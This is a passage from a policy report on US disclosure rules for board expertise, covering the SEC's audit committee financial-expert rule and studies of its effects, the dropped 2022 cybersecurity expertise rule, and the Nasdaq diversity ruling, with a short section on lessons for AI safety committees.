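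This gives her a good case on all five attributes. Her work on the warranty reserve and the service contracts shows that she understands accounting principles and can assess how they apply to estimates. Her work on the subsidiary shows that she understands internal controls, and she has dealt with an audit committee and seen what it does. The board must still decide whether the accounts she dealt with were as complex as the scanner maker's, though they need not come from the same industry. It compares the size and scope of the two companies, notes that both sell equipment with warranties and long service contracts, and concludes that she qualifies.

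The annual report might then state only that the board has determined that she is an audit committee financial expert and that she is independent. The company has to list relevant experience only for someone who qualifies through "other relevant experience", so it need not mention the warranty reserve or even that she qualified by supervising others. Other rules already required a short account of each director's career, which would show that she had run a pump company. A reader could not tell from these disclosures whether she had challenged her finance staff.

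### The safe harbour

Many commenters opposed naming the expert because they feared the title would attract lawsuits. If a company's accounts turned out to be false, shareholders might argue that the person the company called an expert should have noticed. Qualified people might refuse to serve because of that risk.

The main worry was section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It makes directors and others liable for false or misleading statements in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with due care. How much investigation a court expects depends on the person's position and on whether the information came from a named expert, such as the auditor who certified the accounts. A director labeled an "expert" might have had to meet a higher standard than other directors for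 the same document.

The SEC responded with a safe harbour in three parts:

- Designation does not make the person an expert for any legal purpose, including section 11.
- It gives the person no greater duties, obligations or liability than they would have as an ordinary member of the committee and board.
- It does not change the duties, obligations or liability of the other members, so they cannot leave the accounts to the expert.

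The SEC reasoned that section 407 only requires disclosure, and that nothing in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggested Congress wanted to change directors' liability. If courts imposed extra liability on directors for being designated as experts, the rule could drive away the experts it was meant to identify for investors.

The safe harbour prevents the expert designation from adding to a director's liability, but state law sets most of a director's duties, and a state court can still consider what a particular director was able to understand. In 2004 a Delaware court held a director of Emerging Communications liable for approving an unfair buyout price, partly because his experience in finance and telecoms equipped him to recognise that it was unfair. The case did not involve audit committee designation, but it shows that a safe harbour of this kind cannot guarantee that courts will treat experts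 like other directors.

### Annual reports only

Companies soon asked whether they also had to make the disclosure in registration statements. In March 2003 the SEC (2003) issued a correction stating that the rule requires it only in annual reports. A company may instead put the information in its proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote, as long as the annual report refers to it. The agency had already decided that requiring the disclosure in more documents would cost companies more than it would benefit investors.

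As a result, a company can sell shares to the public for the first time without stating whether its audit committee has a financial expert. Buyers may not find out until the first annual report, and the 2003 rule let small companies leave the disclosure out of that report too.

### Reasons for choosing each director

The SEC returned to directors' expertise after the financial crisis. In December 2009 it adopted new disclosure rules by four votes to one, according to JD Supra. The SEC's *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements* (2009) requires companies to state each year which experience, skills or other qualities led the board to choose each director and nominee, including directors who are not up for election. Companies must also describe the board's role in overseeing risk.

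The version proposed that July would have required companies to explain what qualified each director for each committee they sat on, and it mentioned risk assessment skills as an example. Individual investors, unions and pension funds supported the proposal, while most companies and law firms opposed it. Opponents argued that a good board combines people with complementary skills, so describing them one by one would give shareholders little useful information. Some feared that disclosing a director's specialised knowledge could increase that director's liability. Others objected that companies often rotate directors among committees and seldom choose them for a particular one, apart from the audit committee's financial expert.

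The SEC found the rotation argument persuasive and dropped the committee requirement. A company must still disclose a skill relevant to a committee if that skill is why the board chose the person. The agency also removed the reference to risk assessment and left companies to decide what information to give. It deleted the word "qualify" because commenters had pointed out that a director can only qualify if the company has set minimum requirements.

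Under the 2009 rule, the scanner maker would have to explain why the former chief executive is on its board. It might write that she ran a manufacturer for nine years and closely oversaw its finances. Shareholders would learn more about her from this than from the bare title of financial expert. But the board does not have to measure her against any definition or reveal that none of its directors understands, say, computer security. It only has to explain its choice of directors, and every director has some experience it can cite. The 2003 rule, by contrast, can force a company to make the uncomfortable admission that its audit committee has no financial expert.

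The 2009 rule does apply to registration statements, so investors see these reasons before a company first sells its shares. The rule has no safe harbour like the one for financial experts. In 2022 the SEC proposed a disclosure rule for directors' cybersecurity expertise that included a similar safe harbour.

### The bank rule: a duty to have an expert

Congress went further for large banks in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis, which required many of them to have a risk committee with at least one risk-management expert. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, issued the detailed rule in 2014. The rule now applies to bank holding companies with assets of $50 billion or more. It requires an independent director to chair the committee and at least one member to have experience in identifying, assessing and managing the risks of large,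 complex firms. For the biggest holding companies, generally those with $100 billion or more, that experience must be with financial firms.

If a bank has no such expert, the Federal Reserve's examiners can order it to appoint one, whatever its reasons for not having one. The Federal Reserve's definition is much shorter than the SEC's, which lists five attributes, but a supervisor can question the bank about the person's career and disagree with its answer. The SEC mostly lets a company's board decide whether someone qualifies.

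The risk committee must also meet at least quarterly and keep full records of its proceedings, including its decisions. Examiners can learn from these records how the committee used its expertise, which neither SEC rule would reveal. The public learns less, because the bank rule does not require a company to publish the expert's name or the committee's records, and the examiners' findings are confidential.

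## What studies of financial-expert disclosure found

Researchers now have more than twenty years of annual reports for judging the 2003 rule. They have asked whether it changed who sat on audit committees, whether investors learned anything from it, and whether companies' accounts became more reliable. A rule could do one of these without the others. For example, companies might recruit accountants but describe them too vaguely for shareholders to notice.

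### Who sat on audit committees

Companies began naming experts almost at once. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart counted 146 financial experts on the boards of S&P 500 companies in 2003 and 832 in 2004, according to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005). The share of boards with at least one named expert rose from 21% to 91%. Much of this increase must reflect the rule's timing, because it did not cover most companies until partway through 2003.

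Some of the experts were recruits, and others were existing members given a new title. Nearly half of the experts who were new to audit committees in 2004 were also new to the board. Costco's finance chief told the magazine CFO that the retailer had asked the chairman of its audit committee, the investor Charles Munger, to consider accepting the title. Munger easily qualified, but giving him the title did not add to the committee's knowledge of accounting.

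About two years after the rule took effect, the magazine reviewed Fortune 500 companies' disclosures to shareholders. More than half of the roughly 850 named experts were current or former chief executives, about 16% were former chief financial officers, and 8% had been public auditors. *Audit Committee Financial Experts* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and Neal, 2006) found similar results in the first year of disclosure. Virtually every company stated whether it had an expert, and most of the experts had no background in accounting or finance.

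Carcello, Hollingsworth and Neal also found that companies did not give the title to many members who seemed to qualify, especially when a colleague already had it. Fear of lawsuits may explain this, despite the SEC's safe harbour. Constellation Energy told CFO magazine that it had named one former audit partner and had not asked whether anyone else qualified, because the rule did not require it to. The health insurer WellPoint named all five members of its committee. The number of named experts therefore does not reliably show how much a committee knows about accounting.

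Counting careers instead of titles avoids this problem, because boards can't change a person's career history by giving them a title. Szerwo (2017), in *Audit Committee Expertise*, classed people as accounting experts if they had worked as auditors, chief financial officers, chief accounting officers or controllers, or were certified public accountants. On average, these experts made up 19.5% of an audit committee in 2002 and 36.7% in 2014. The share of committees with a former audit firm partner rose from 12.9% to 28% over the same period.

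In *The Role of Firm Status in Appointments of Accounting Financial Experts*, Erkens and Bonner (2013) studied 1,500 large and mid-sized American companies from 1999 to 2008. They found that many were reluctant to appoint accounting experts despite pressure from regulators, and that high-status companies were less likely to appoint them.

A powerful chief executive may be another obstacle. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, scored American chief executives from 0 to 12 on signs of power, such as founding the company, chairing its board, or having social ties to the directors who nominate new members. Their data covered 21,039 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year) from 2006 to 2017. An average company had a 13% chance of appointing an accounting expert to its audit committee in a given year. That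 chance was about three percentage points lower when the chief executive was at the 75th percentile of power than at the 25th. Companies with powerful chief executives were also less likely to choose experts who had long experience, high standing or no social ties to the chief executive.

Public criticism can lead a company to appoint a financial expert. After the discount website Groupon had to correct its published accounts, journalists and academics pointed out that its audit committee had no accounting expert. Bedford and colleagues report that within months the company appointed a former partner of the audit firm Deloitte to chair the committee.

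### What the annual reports told investors

Carcello, Hollingsworth and Neal found that companies disclosed little about their experts' backgrounds. CFO magazine reported that Dow Chemical described the marketing career of one of its experts, the chief executive of the appliance maker Whirlpool, without indicating what financial expertise he had. Citigroup named a psychologist and former university president without mentioning any financial experience. Intel and Goldman Sachs both named John Browne, the head of BP, and left out that he had been a chief financial officer in the 1980s. Shareholders could not have told from these descriptions that Browne was by far the closest to what Congress had in mind.

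The magazine then telephoned companies in the Fortune 100 whose experts had unclear qualifications, and graded each board on its best expert. Twenty-six companies earned an A and nine an F. Of the 93 companies that had to disclose, 45 had named someone who had once been a financial executive. The experts were often qualified, then, but shareholders could not tell this from the documents they received. Even when asked, Citigroup said it had no further information on any of its experts.

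The SEC did little to improve this. Its staff checked that the disclosure was there but did not assess its quality, a person familiar with the process told CFO.

### How share prices responded to new experts

Share prices are another way to test whether investors care about expertise. In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, Defond, Hann and Hu (2005) examined 702 newly appointed outside directors assigned to audit committees before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect. They measured the company's cumulative abnormal share return over the three days around each appointment's announcement.

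An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that the movement of the whole market does not account for. To estimate it, researchers first look at how the share behaved in an earlier period. In a later study of directors, Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren, in *Director skill sets* (2018), used 210 trading days that ended about nine weeks before the event. Suppose that over such a period a share typically moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and that the company then announces a new director:

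| | Market return | Expected share return | Actual share return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Announcement day | −1.5% | −1.8% | −0.7% | +1.1% |
| Day after | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| Total | −1.0% | −1.2% | +0.1% | +1.3% |

The share price hardly moved, but in a falling market that was 1.3% better than expected. If the company was worth $1 billion, investors valued it at about $13 million more than they otherwise would have. A single result like this proves nothing, because a sales figure or a takeover rumour could have caused it. Over hundreds of appointments, such coincidences should largely cancel out.

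DeFond and colleagues found that share prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert, but found no reaction to other kinds of financial expert, such as people who had supervised finance staff. CFO reported an average gain of 1.3% for accounting experts. The gain was concentrated among companies with relatively strong corporate governance, possibly because well-run boards make better use of an expert's knowledge.

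These results count against the SEC's decision to widen its definition, since investors had responded favorably to the appointment of people the narrow proposal covered but had not reacted to most of those the final rule added. The results are weaker evidence about disclosure, because the appointments came before the rule and investors were reacting to news of a person whose career they could look up, not to an official title. A price change also measures only what investors expect of a director, who may turn out to be ineffective.

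Other studies had similar results. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* covered 136 appointments between 1990 and 2001 and found that share prices rose when the new member had financial expertise. But the companies chose to announce these appointments, presumably when they expected investors to be pleased. According to Szerwo, later researchers found that share prices fell when accounting experts left, but not when other directors did. In Germany, Kieback, Thomsen and Watrin (2022) found a clear positive reaction to financial experts who also knew the company's industry.

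### Whether the accounts became more reliable

Nobody outside the room can observe how well an audit committee oversees the accounts, so researchers look for traces of it in the accounts themselves. Szerwo used three:

- Restatements, in which a company withdraws published accounts because of a serious error and corrects them.
- Accruals quality. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before the cash changes hands, and their quality is low if much of that cash never appears.
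- Material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's internal controls. Auditors of all but the smallest listed companies have to report them.

Others measure earnings management, which is managers' use of accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they are.

On average, companies with more financial expertise on their audit committees have better accounts. In *Audit committee financial expertise and earnings quality*, Bilal, Chen and Komal (2018) combined 90 studies covering 165,529 firm-years, because individual studies had disagreed, and found a positive relationship overall. They suggested that regulators tighten the definition of an expert and ask for at least two. In a recent review, *Audit Committee Financial Experts*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits in studies from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But they also concluded that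 section 407 of the Act concerns "appearance" more than "substance", and that adding experts is not enough to make a committee effective.

Szerwo's own results complicate the case for accountants. The data covered 24,163 firm-years from 4,543 companies between 2006 and 2014. Companies with a larger share of financial experts of any kind had better accruals quality and fewer material weaknesses, but no fewer restatements. Accounting experts, including former audit partners, did no better than other financial experts on any of the three measures.

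Szerwo then split the former partners by when they had first joined the audit committee of any listed American company. Only those who had joined before 2002 were associated with better results, which appeared on all three measures. Adding one of this earlier group to a committee of four lowered the predicted chance of a restatement from 2.1% to 1.2%. Szerwo inferred that the later appointees were weaker monitors and that section 407 had not worked as lawmakers intended. If so, companies that appointed former partners because they wanted an auditor's scrutiny chose better monitors than companies that did so in response to a rule.

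Experience and selection could instead explain the finding. Anyone who joined an audit committee before 2002 and still sat on one in 2010 had years more practice than a newcomer, and several boards may have had time to drop weaker members. The finding is also fragile. Szerwo tested only for effects in the expected direction, and two of the three results would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold in a two-sided test.

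### Experts whom managers can ignore

A committee member may spot a problem but fail to persuade the managers responsible to fix it. Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, measured the status of audit committee members relative to their company's managers, based on how many other boards they sat on and whether they had attended an elite university. They compared relative status with accounting irregularities, meaning cases of alleged fraud or deliberate misreporting that led to settled lawsuits or government action.

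Expertise was associated with fewer irregularities only on committees that also had high status. The chance of an irregularity in a given year was 2.8% overall, and high status lowered it by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Between 2001 and 2008, the average number of experts per committee rose every year while committees' relative status fell. Badolato and colleagues concluded that pressure to appoint experts may have made some committees less able to stop managers from manipulating profits.

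Bedford and colleagues found that powerful chief executives were more likely to use accounting discretion to reach or just beat analysts' profit forecasts when the experts on their audit committees were inexperienced, of low status or socially close to them. This is compatible with the result on elite degrees, although an elite degree is a crude measure of whether someone can stand up to a chief executive.

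Researchers disagree about whether expertise helps more in well-governed or badly governed companies. Defond and colleagues found that investors valued accounting experts mainly where governance was strong. Carcello, Hollingsworth and Klein (2008), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*, found that other forms of good governance could substitute for expertise in restraining earnings management, which suggests that experts add most where governance is otherwise weak. These findings could both be right, because the first study measured investors' expectations and the second measured earnings management.

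### How directors' skills combine

The SEC's 2009 rule requires companies to explain why they chose each director, which gave researchers data on many more kinds of expertise. Adams and colleagues collected these explanations from 1,031 American companies for 2010 to 2013, excluding banks and utilities, and used keyword searches to sort them into 20 skills. For instance, they counted a description containing the word "risk" as risk management. The data therefore record the skills companies claimed their directors had, which the directors may not have had.

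Companies credited the average outside director with three skills. Every board claimed to have someone with finance and accounting skills, but only 27.6% claimed to have someone with risk management skills, and fewer than 10% claimed to have someone with science skills.

Adams and colleagues tested whether companies' claims about directors' skills were informative. When the same person sat on several boards, the companies' lists of skills overlapped by about 62%, so they were not all copying the same biography. On average, companies credited only about a third of a committee's members with the skill that matched its work, so they were not just restating committee duties either. Adams and colleagues took this as a sign that the disclosures were informative. It also means that shareholders often could not learn from them what qualified a director for a particular committee. The SEC had proposed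 requiring companies to disclose this, but dropped the requirement.

Companies whose boards had a wider range of skills performed slightly worse. Adams and colleagues compared companies by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, they found that Tobin's Q was about 2.4% lower at companies whose boards had three more skills.

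Their explanation is that directors with little common ground find it hard to understand each other. They measured common ground with the Blau index, which is 1 − Σp², where p is each skill's share of all the skills that the company lists for its directors. If half of the listed skills are finance and half are management, the index is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If they are spread evenly over six different skills, it is 1 − 6 × (1/6)² = 0.83, close to the study's average. Companies with a higher index, and so less common ground, also tended to have a lower Tobin's Q. Investors reacted somewhat better to the departure of a director with a skill that no colleague shared than to other departures, though the evidence for this was weak. An earlier paper, *Do Opposites Attract?* (Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja, 2012), also found worse results at companies whose directors differed more in expertise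 and incentives.

These findings suggest that a lone specialist may struggle to get a point across, and they support Bilal and colleagues' advice to have two experts, who can at least follow and check each other's arguments. They don't show that boards should avoid unusual specialists.

### Did expertise cause any of this?

Almost all of these findings are correlations, and many would appear even if expertise made no difference, because well-run companies produce reliable accounts and also appeal to cautious accountants considering a directorship. Rich (2009) pointed out that comparing companies with and without accounting experts does not show whether a company's accounts improve after it appoints one.

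Several researchers have tried to rule out this kind of matching. Szerwo checked whether good accounts in one year predicted the appointment of a former audit partner in the next, and found no sign that they did. Bedford and colleagues considered whether accounting experts were avoiding powerful chief executives, rather than the chief executives avoiding them. If so, experts should have left such companies more often or demanded higher pay to join them, but they did neither.

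Directors' deaths come closer to an experiment because companies do not choose when they happen. *Is Director Industry Experience Valuable?* compared share prices after the deaths of 200 outside directors and found larger falls when the director had experience in the company's industry. The researchers could not completely rule out that certain companies and directors were suited to each other in ways the data did not capture.

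Such corrections can go badly wrong. To isolate the effect of diverse skills, Adams and colleagues used two factors that might affect whom a board recruits but not how the company performs, one of which was whether its headquarters was near a major airport. The resulting estimate implied that three extra skills reduced Tobin's Q by 32%, which they called clearly too large.

Relabelling causes a different error. When Costco gave Munger the title, its count of named experts rose from zero to one, but its oversight stayed the same. If many companies did this, a study comparing them before and after they named an expert will show little improvement, however useful newly recruited experts were. Researchers can instead classify people by career, but Carcello, Hollingsworth and Neal found that companies had named experts whom the usual methods of classification would have missed.

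There is much stronger evidence that expertise helps than that disclosing it does. The effect of the disclosure rule, section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, is harder still to separate from the effects of other reforms in 2002 and the following years. The Act also created a new supervisor for auditors, tightened the rules on their independence and made them test companies' internal controls. Accounts became more reliable afterwards, but section 407 applied to nearly every listed company at about the same time, leaving no similar group without the rule for comparison. Szerwo's study period starts in 2006 to keep the other reforms constant. That makes the comparison between kinds of expert fairer, but it cannot show what would have happened without the disclosure rule.

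### What could carry over to AI safety

The findings about how companies respond to a disclosure rule are the most likely to apply to frontier AI developers, because those responses have little to do with accounting. If the rule defined expertise loosely, a developer could call an existing committee member a safety expert, as Costco called Munger a financial expert, and publish a biography that leaves out the relevant part of the person's career. Chief executives who want less scrutiny have the same reason to prefer lenient overseers in both fields. At a listed company they have to influence the choice of audit committee members informally, whereas OpenAI's chief executive or a designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group.

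The share-price results are harder to apply to AI safety oversight. Investors could recognise an accounting expert from a professional qualification or a career at an audit firm. No equivalent licence exists for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and few people can have done that work for ten years. Share prices also measure a director's value to shareholders. An audit committee protects shareholders when it catches a false profit figure, but a safety committee that does its job well may lower the share price by stopping a lucrative launch.

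The largest gap is that there is no standard for measuring whether an AI safety committee has succeeded. Accountants have agreed principles, outside auditors check accounts against them, and companies that restate their accounts publicly admit the originals were wrong. AI developers have no agreed standard for deciding that a model is safe enough, no long tradition of outside audit, and no public record of withdrawn safety findings. If a committee approves a model and nothing terrible happens, its members may have judged well or been lucky, and if it delays a model, outsiders may never learn whether the danger was real.

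There are also far too few frontier AI developers to compare committees with and without experts. Szerwo had 24,163 firm-years and still thought that 666 restatements might be too few to reveal an effect. If the twelve companies that METR found with frontier safety policies made serious errors as often as Szerwo's companies restated their accounts, there would be about one error among them every three years.

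Researchers could instead run an experiment in which they give members of safety oversight bodies a safety report with several planted errors, such as a test run on a version of the model that refuses most requests. They could then see whether members with relevant expertise find more of the errors. This would show whether expertise helps people notice a problem, but not whether they would oppose a chief executive over it.

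## Cybersecurity expertise: a disclosure rule proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2023

For almost twenty years, accounting was the only field in which the SEC made companies disclose whether they had an expert. In March 2022 the agency proposed a similar rule for cybersecurity, as part of a package that would also make companies report serious cyberattacks within days. Cybersecurity is closer to AI safety than accounting is, because it changes fast and has no single licence that identifies an expert. The SEC dropped the expertise rule in July 2023, and opponents of a similar rule for AI safety could reuse most of its reasons.

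### Item 407(j)

Under the proposed rule, known as Item 407(j), a company with a cybersecurity expert on its board would have to name that director and "fully describe the nature of the expertise". The SEC (2022) wanted this in the annual report and, when directors were up for election, in the proxy statement too. It did not define expertise, but listed three things for a company to consider:

- work experience in cybersecurity, for instance as a security officer, auditor or engineer, or as a manager who handled attacks
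- a degree or certification in cybersecurity
- other knowledge, skills or background in the field, such as in risk management or planning for disruptions.

The list was not exhaustive, and a director did not have to meet all three criteria. A financial expert, by contrast, must have all five attributes in the SEC's definition, but the company usually doesn't have to describe how the person acquired them. Item 407(j) would have set almost no test for expertise but required a full description of it, so readers could have judged it for themselves. If one director of the scanner maker in the earlier example had run a hospital group's security team for six years, and another had earned a certificate on a two-day course, the company could have named both as experts but would have had to describe each one's expertise.

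Section 407 requires a company without a financial expert to say so and explain why. The proposed rule would not have required this for cybersecurity experts, though the SEC asked the public whether it should. Readers could have guessed from a company's silence that it had no expert, but the board might instead have been applying a strict standard for who counted as one.

The proposal also included a safe harbour modelled on the one for financial experts, so being named as a cybersecurity expert would not have increased a director's liability.

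### Pressure, scarcity and the place of expertise

Investors and others who supported the item wanted more information for comparing boards and voting on directors. One called board expertise a "useful starting point" for assessing a company's approach to cybersecurity, according to the SEC's (2023) final rule. A bipartisan group of seven senators also wrote in support, according to a statement by SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw.

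Many commenters disagreed because they saw cybersecurity as one of many risks that directors oversee without technical training. They thought boards needed broad oversight skills more than a specialist in one subject. According to Governance Intelligence's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element* (2023), the National Association of Corporate Directors argued that an expert could not make up for poor oversight processes and that the whole board remained responsible. The association wanted companies to disclose the expertise of management, which does the work of reducing the risk.

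Opponents also argued that the rule would push companies to appoint specialists, that there were too few of them, and that smaller companies would struggle most. Some commenters feared that boards would become less diverse if they all recruited from the same small pool, or that companies would spend money on a director that would be better spent on defences. Others warned that hackers and foreign governments might target the named experts.

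According to *What's Next for Director Cyber Expertise?* (Ervine, 2023), Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division responsible for company disclosures, said the agency had not meant to influence who sat on boards. The opponents' prediction was still reasonable, given how quickly companies had found financial experts after 2003. But that prediction is hard to reconcile with the argument that investors don't need the information, because disclosure puts pressure on a company only if somebody reads it and cares. The shortage of candidates is a stronger objection, although Item 407(j) would have been easier on companies without an expert than section 407 is.

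Some opponents suggested that companies instead disclose other signs of competence, such as the outside experts a board relies on, its directors' training, or how often it meets the chief information security officer, who is in charge of protecting the company's systems. Almost everyone who commented on the safe harbour supported it, whether or not they supported the rest of the proposal.

### What the SEC adopted instead

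The commissioners approved the final package by three votes to two on 26 July 2023, without Item 407(j). In its place, a new Item 106 requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they handle cybersecurity risk. This requirement applies to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2023.

| | Proposed, March 2022 | Adopted, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' expertise | Name each director who has it and describe it fully | No requirement |
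| Responsibility on the board | Whether the full board, particular directors or a committee oversees the risk | A description of the board's oversight and the name of any committee responsible |
| How the board learns about the risk | The process, and how often the board discusses the subject | The process only |
| Strategy | Whether and how the board considers the risk in business strategy and financial oversight | No requirement |
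| Management's expertise | The relevant expertise of the managers responsible | The same, in enough detail to "fully describe" it |

The SEC gave several reasons for dropping Item 407(j). It was persuaded that managers design and run most of a company's security, and that directors with broad skills often oversee their work effectively "without specific subject matter expertise". It accepted that directors' expertise might not be material (important to a reasonable investor's decision) for every company. It also thought that investors could make sound decisions from the new disclosures on processes and management, and that a company that considered an expert director necessary would probably say so there.

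The SEC's first reason shows that managers need expertise, but not that directors can do without it. A director who cannot follow the security officer's briefing has to trust it. The SEC said that directors without expertise "often" oversee managers well, but did not say how often. Its last reason depends on companies volunteering the information, and a company that should have an expert but lacks one has little reason to disclose that.

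Crenshaw, who voted for the package, called the disclosure of management's expertise an important first step and said the SEC should keep considering disclosure of the board's expertise. Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against it, objecting that even the reduced rules went beyond the agency's authority, resembled a compliance checklist, and might show hackers which companies to attack.

The SEC also rejected a recommendation to require the Item 106 disclosures in registration statements, because it wanted to limit the burden on companies. As with the disclosures about financial experts, investors may therefore not see them until a company's first annual report after it goes public. The company must still tell buyers about any cybersecurity risk that is material to the offering.

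### What companies disclosed voluntarily

Many large companies disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise anyway. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) tracked disclosures since 2019 by 80 of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. The last two rows below concern subjects that Item 106 now covers.

| Share of companies that disclosed | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
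| Seeking cybersecurity expertise for the board | 27% | 43% | 62% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity in at least one director's biography | 46% | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| Either of these | 53% | 70% | 78% | 86% |
| Which manager briefs the board on cybersecurity | 27% | 32% | 56% | 89% |
| Using an independent outside adviser | 14% | 23% | 43% | 99% |

The headline figure of 86% includes the roughly 12% of sampled companies that said they were looking for cybersecurity expertise but did not say that any current director had it.

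The proposal and its withdrawal had no obvious effect on directors' biographies. Mentions of cybersecurity in them rose fastest between 2019 and 2021, before the SEC's proposal, and more slowly afterwards. Statements that a board was seeking such expertise rose fastest between 2021 and 2023, when the SEC made its proposal, and kept rising after the agency dropped it. Disclosures on the subjects covered by Item 106 jumped once the rule was in force. This suggests that voluntary disclosure can become widespread among very large companies, but that a requirement gets the rest to disclose much faster. It doesn't show how smaller companies behave.

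The rise in cybersecurity experience listed in directors' biographies also overstates how much boards changed. Ervine reported that, in an earlier edition of its study, EY found that most of the increase came from companies adding such experience to the biographies of longer-standing directors. Some boards did recruit people such as former heads of information technology and intelligence officials. The additions to existing biographies may be accurate, but they resemble Costco's decision to give an existing director the title of financial expert. EY found the same pattern for AI. In 2025, 44% of the companies mentioned AI as a skill their directors had or their boards wanted.

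Practical Securities Law's *SEC Declines to Require Identification of Cybersecurity Expertise on Board* reviewed the 25 largest companies in the Fortune 500 and found that a slight majority included cybersecurity in their skills matrix, either by name or under a broader heading such as technology. Only a third highlighted it in a director's biography, and only a handful of those explained how the director had gained it, for example through a certificate, a previous job or military service. Item 407(j) would have required that explanation. The 2009 rule on directors' qualifications still leads some companies to explain this, but only where cybersecurity is among the reasons the board chose the director.

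Broad headings make the matrices hard to interpret. The security company Zscaler, which has a commercial interest in boards taking the subject seriously, found that only 17% of S&P 500 companies listed cybersecurity as a separate skill. Those that did credited an average of 4.4 directors with it. Zscaler also found that one property company put cybersecurity into a category for previous board experience, so its matrix showed every director as having the skill.

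Estimates of how many boards have an expert therefore depend heavily on who is counting. In MyLogIQ's *Cybersecurity Oversight Benchmarking Report* (2022), 11% of S&P 500 directors disclosed cybersecurity expertise, which comes to more than one per board. But another analysis, cited in the research paper *Inexpert Supervision*, found that only 12% of S&P 500 boards had any such director. The paper's own check of 1,000 randomly chosen proxy statements from a wider range of companies put the share below 15%. The SEC left expertise undefined because the field is so varied, and these figures show the drawback of that choice. With a full description of each director's background, outsiders could at least have applied their own standard.

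Directors have mixed views on specialists. Nearly half of those in a recent survey thought that board members need cybersecurity expertise, according to *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness* (Geller, 2026). But in PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of listed American companies, only 27% rated specialised expertise in fields such as cybersecurity or AI as very important in their next recruit, compared with 81% for fitting in with the board's culture.

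Hong Kong's stock exchange now requires companies to publish a skills matrix. According to The Standard's *Fewer than 1pc of HSCI large‑cap directors have AI‑related expertise*, 61% of 100 large companies did so in the first full year of the new rules, compared with 80% of the S&P 500, where matrices are voluntary. Among the information technology companies, the share was 17%. Evidently, a new requirement takes time to work, and investors' expectations in the United States have so far led a larger share of companies to publish a matrix.

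### The Nasdaq decision

A stock exchange could in principle require the disclosure the SEC dropped, since exchanges write their own rules for the companies they list. But the SEC has to approve those rules, and may do so only if they are consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In December 2024 a federal appeals court interpreted that condition strictly in a case about board diversity.

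The SEC had approved the Nasdaq exchange's rule in August 2021. It required most listed companies to have at least two diverse directors, including one woman and one person who was LGBTQ+ or from a racial minority, or to explain why they did not. Companies also had to publish a table of their directors' self-reported characteristics. Nasdaq would check that a company had given an explanation but would not judge it, much as British regulators do under comply or explain.

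Two groups opposed to the rule challenged the SEC's approval, and the full Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck it down by nine votes to eight. The SEC had argued that investors wanted the information and that disclosure is a central purpose of the Act. The majority answered that an exchange's disclosure rule must serve one of the Act's aims, such as preventing fraud and manipulation or removing barriers to competition, because disclosure is not an end in itself under the Act. It saw no link between those aims and the race, sex or sexual orientation of directors. It also thought that a policy this significant needed clearer permission from Congress. The dissenting judges argued that the SEC has only a limited role in reviewing rules that a private exchange sets for itself, and that this rule complied with the Act. Nasdaq did not appeal.

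Nasdaq's rule failed even though it let companies explain why they did not comply. An exchange that wanted companies to disclose cybersecurity or AI safety experts, or explain why they had none, would face the same question about the Act's purposes. It would have a better case than Nasdaq, because a director who understands security may notice when a company misleads investors about it. But the link between expertise and catching misleading statements is weaker for these experts than for accounting experts, who look for false figures in the accounts. The exchanges' rules on independent audit committees are even safer from challenge, because Congress ordered them in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

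The ruling binds only courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and other appeals courts could disagree. But its practical reach is wider, because an opponent based in one of those states can bring a challenge there, and a court that strikes down the SEC's approval ends the rule for companies everywhere. The decision does not directly limit disclosure rules that the SEC writes itself, which rest on other parts of the securities laws.

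Before the ruling, the proportion of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American stocks, that published any figures on board diversity rose from 45.1% in 2020 to 93.3% in 2024. *2025 Proxy Season Disclosure Trends* (2025) attributes the rise to large investors and state laws as well as to Nasdaq. The trend then reversed, as SustainabilityHQ reported in *At Big Companies, Board Diversity Disclosure Falls by Over 30%*. The ruling was only one cause, since the federal government had also turned against diversity programmes, but companies evidently did not regard disclosure as settled practice.

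### The SEC's review of its disclosure rules

In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a full review of Regulation S-K, which contains most of the disclosure rules outside the financial statements, including those on financial experts, directors' qualifications and cybersecurity. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) complained that the regulation produces a mass of immaterial information and asked for suggestions by April.

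Item 106 is an obvious candidate for cuts. Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested simplifying it to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies", according to BCLP's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*. Five banking and securities trade associations asked the SEC to rescind it or at least narrow it. According to Gharia (2026), *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, they argued that companies had converged on boilerplate that gives investors little information but still helps attackers. If they are right about the boilerplate, the high figures in EY's study partly measure how many companies have adopted the standard wording. The boilerplate could equally be a reason for the SEC to ask for more specific information.

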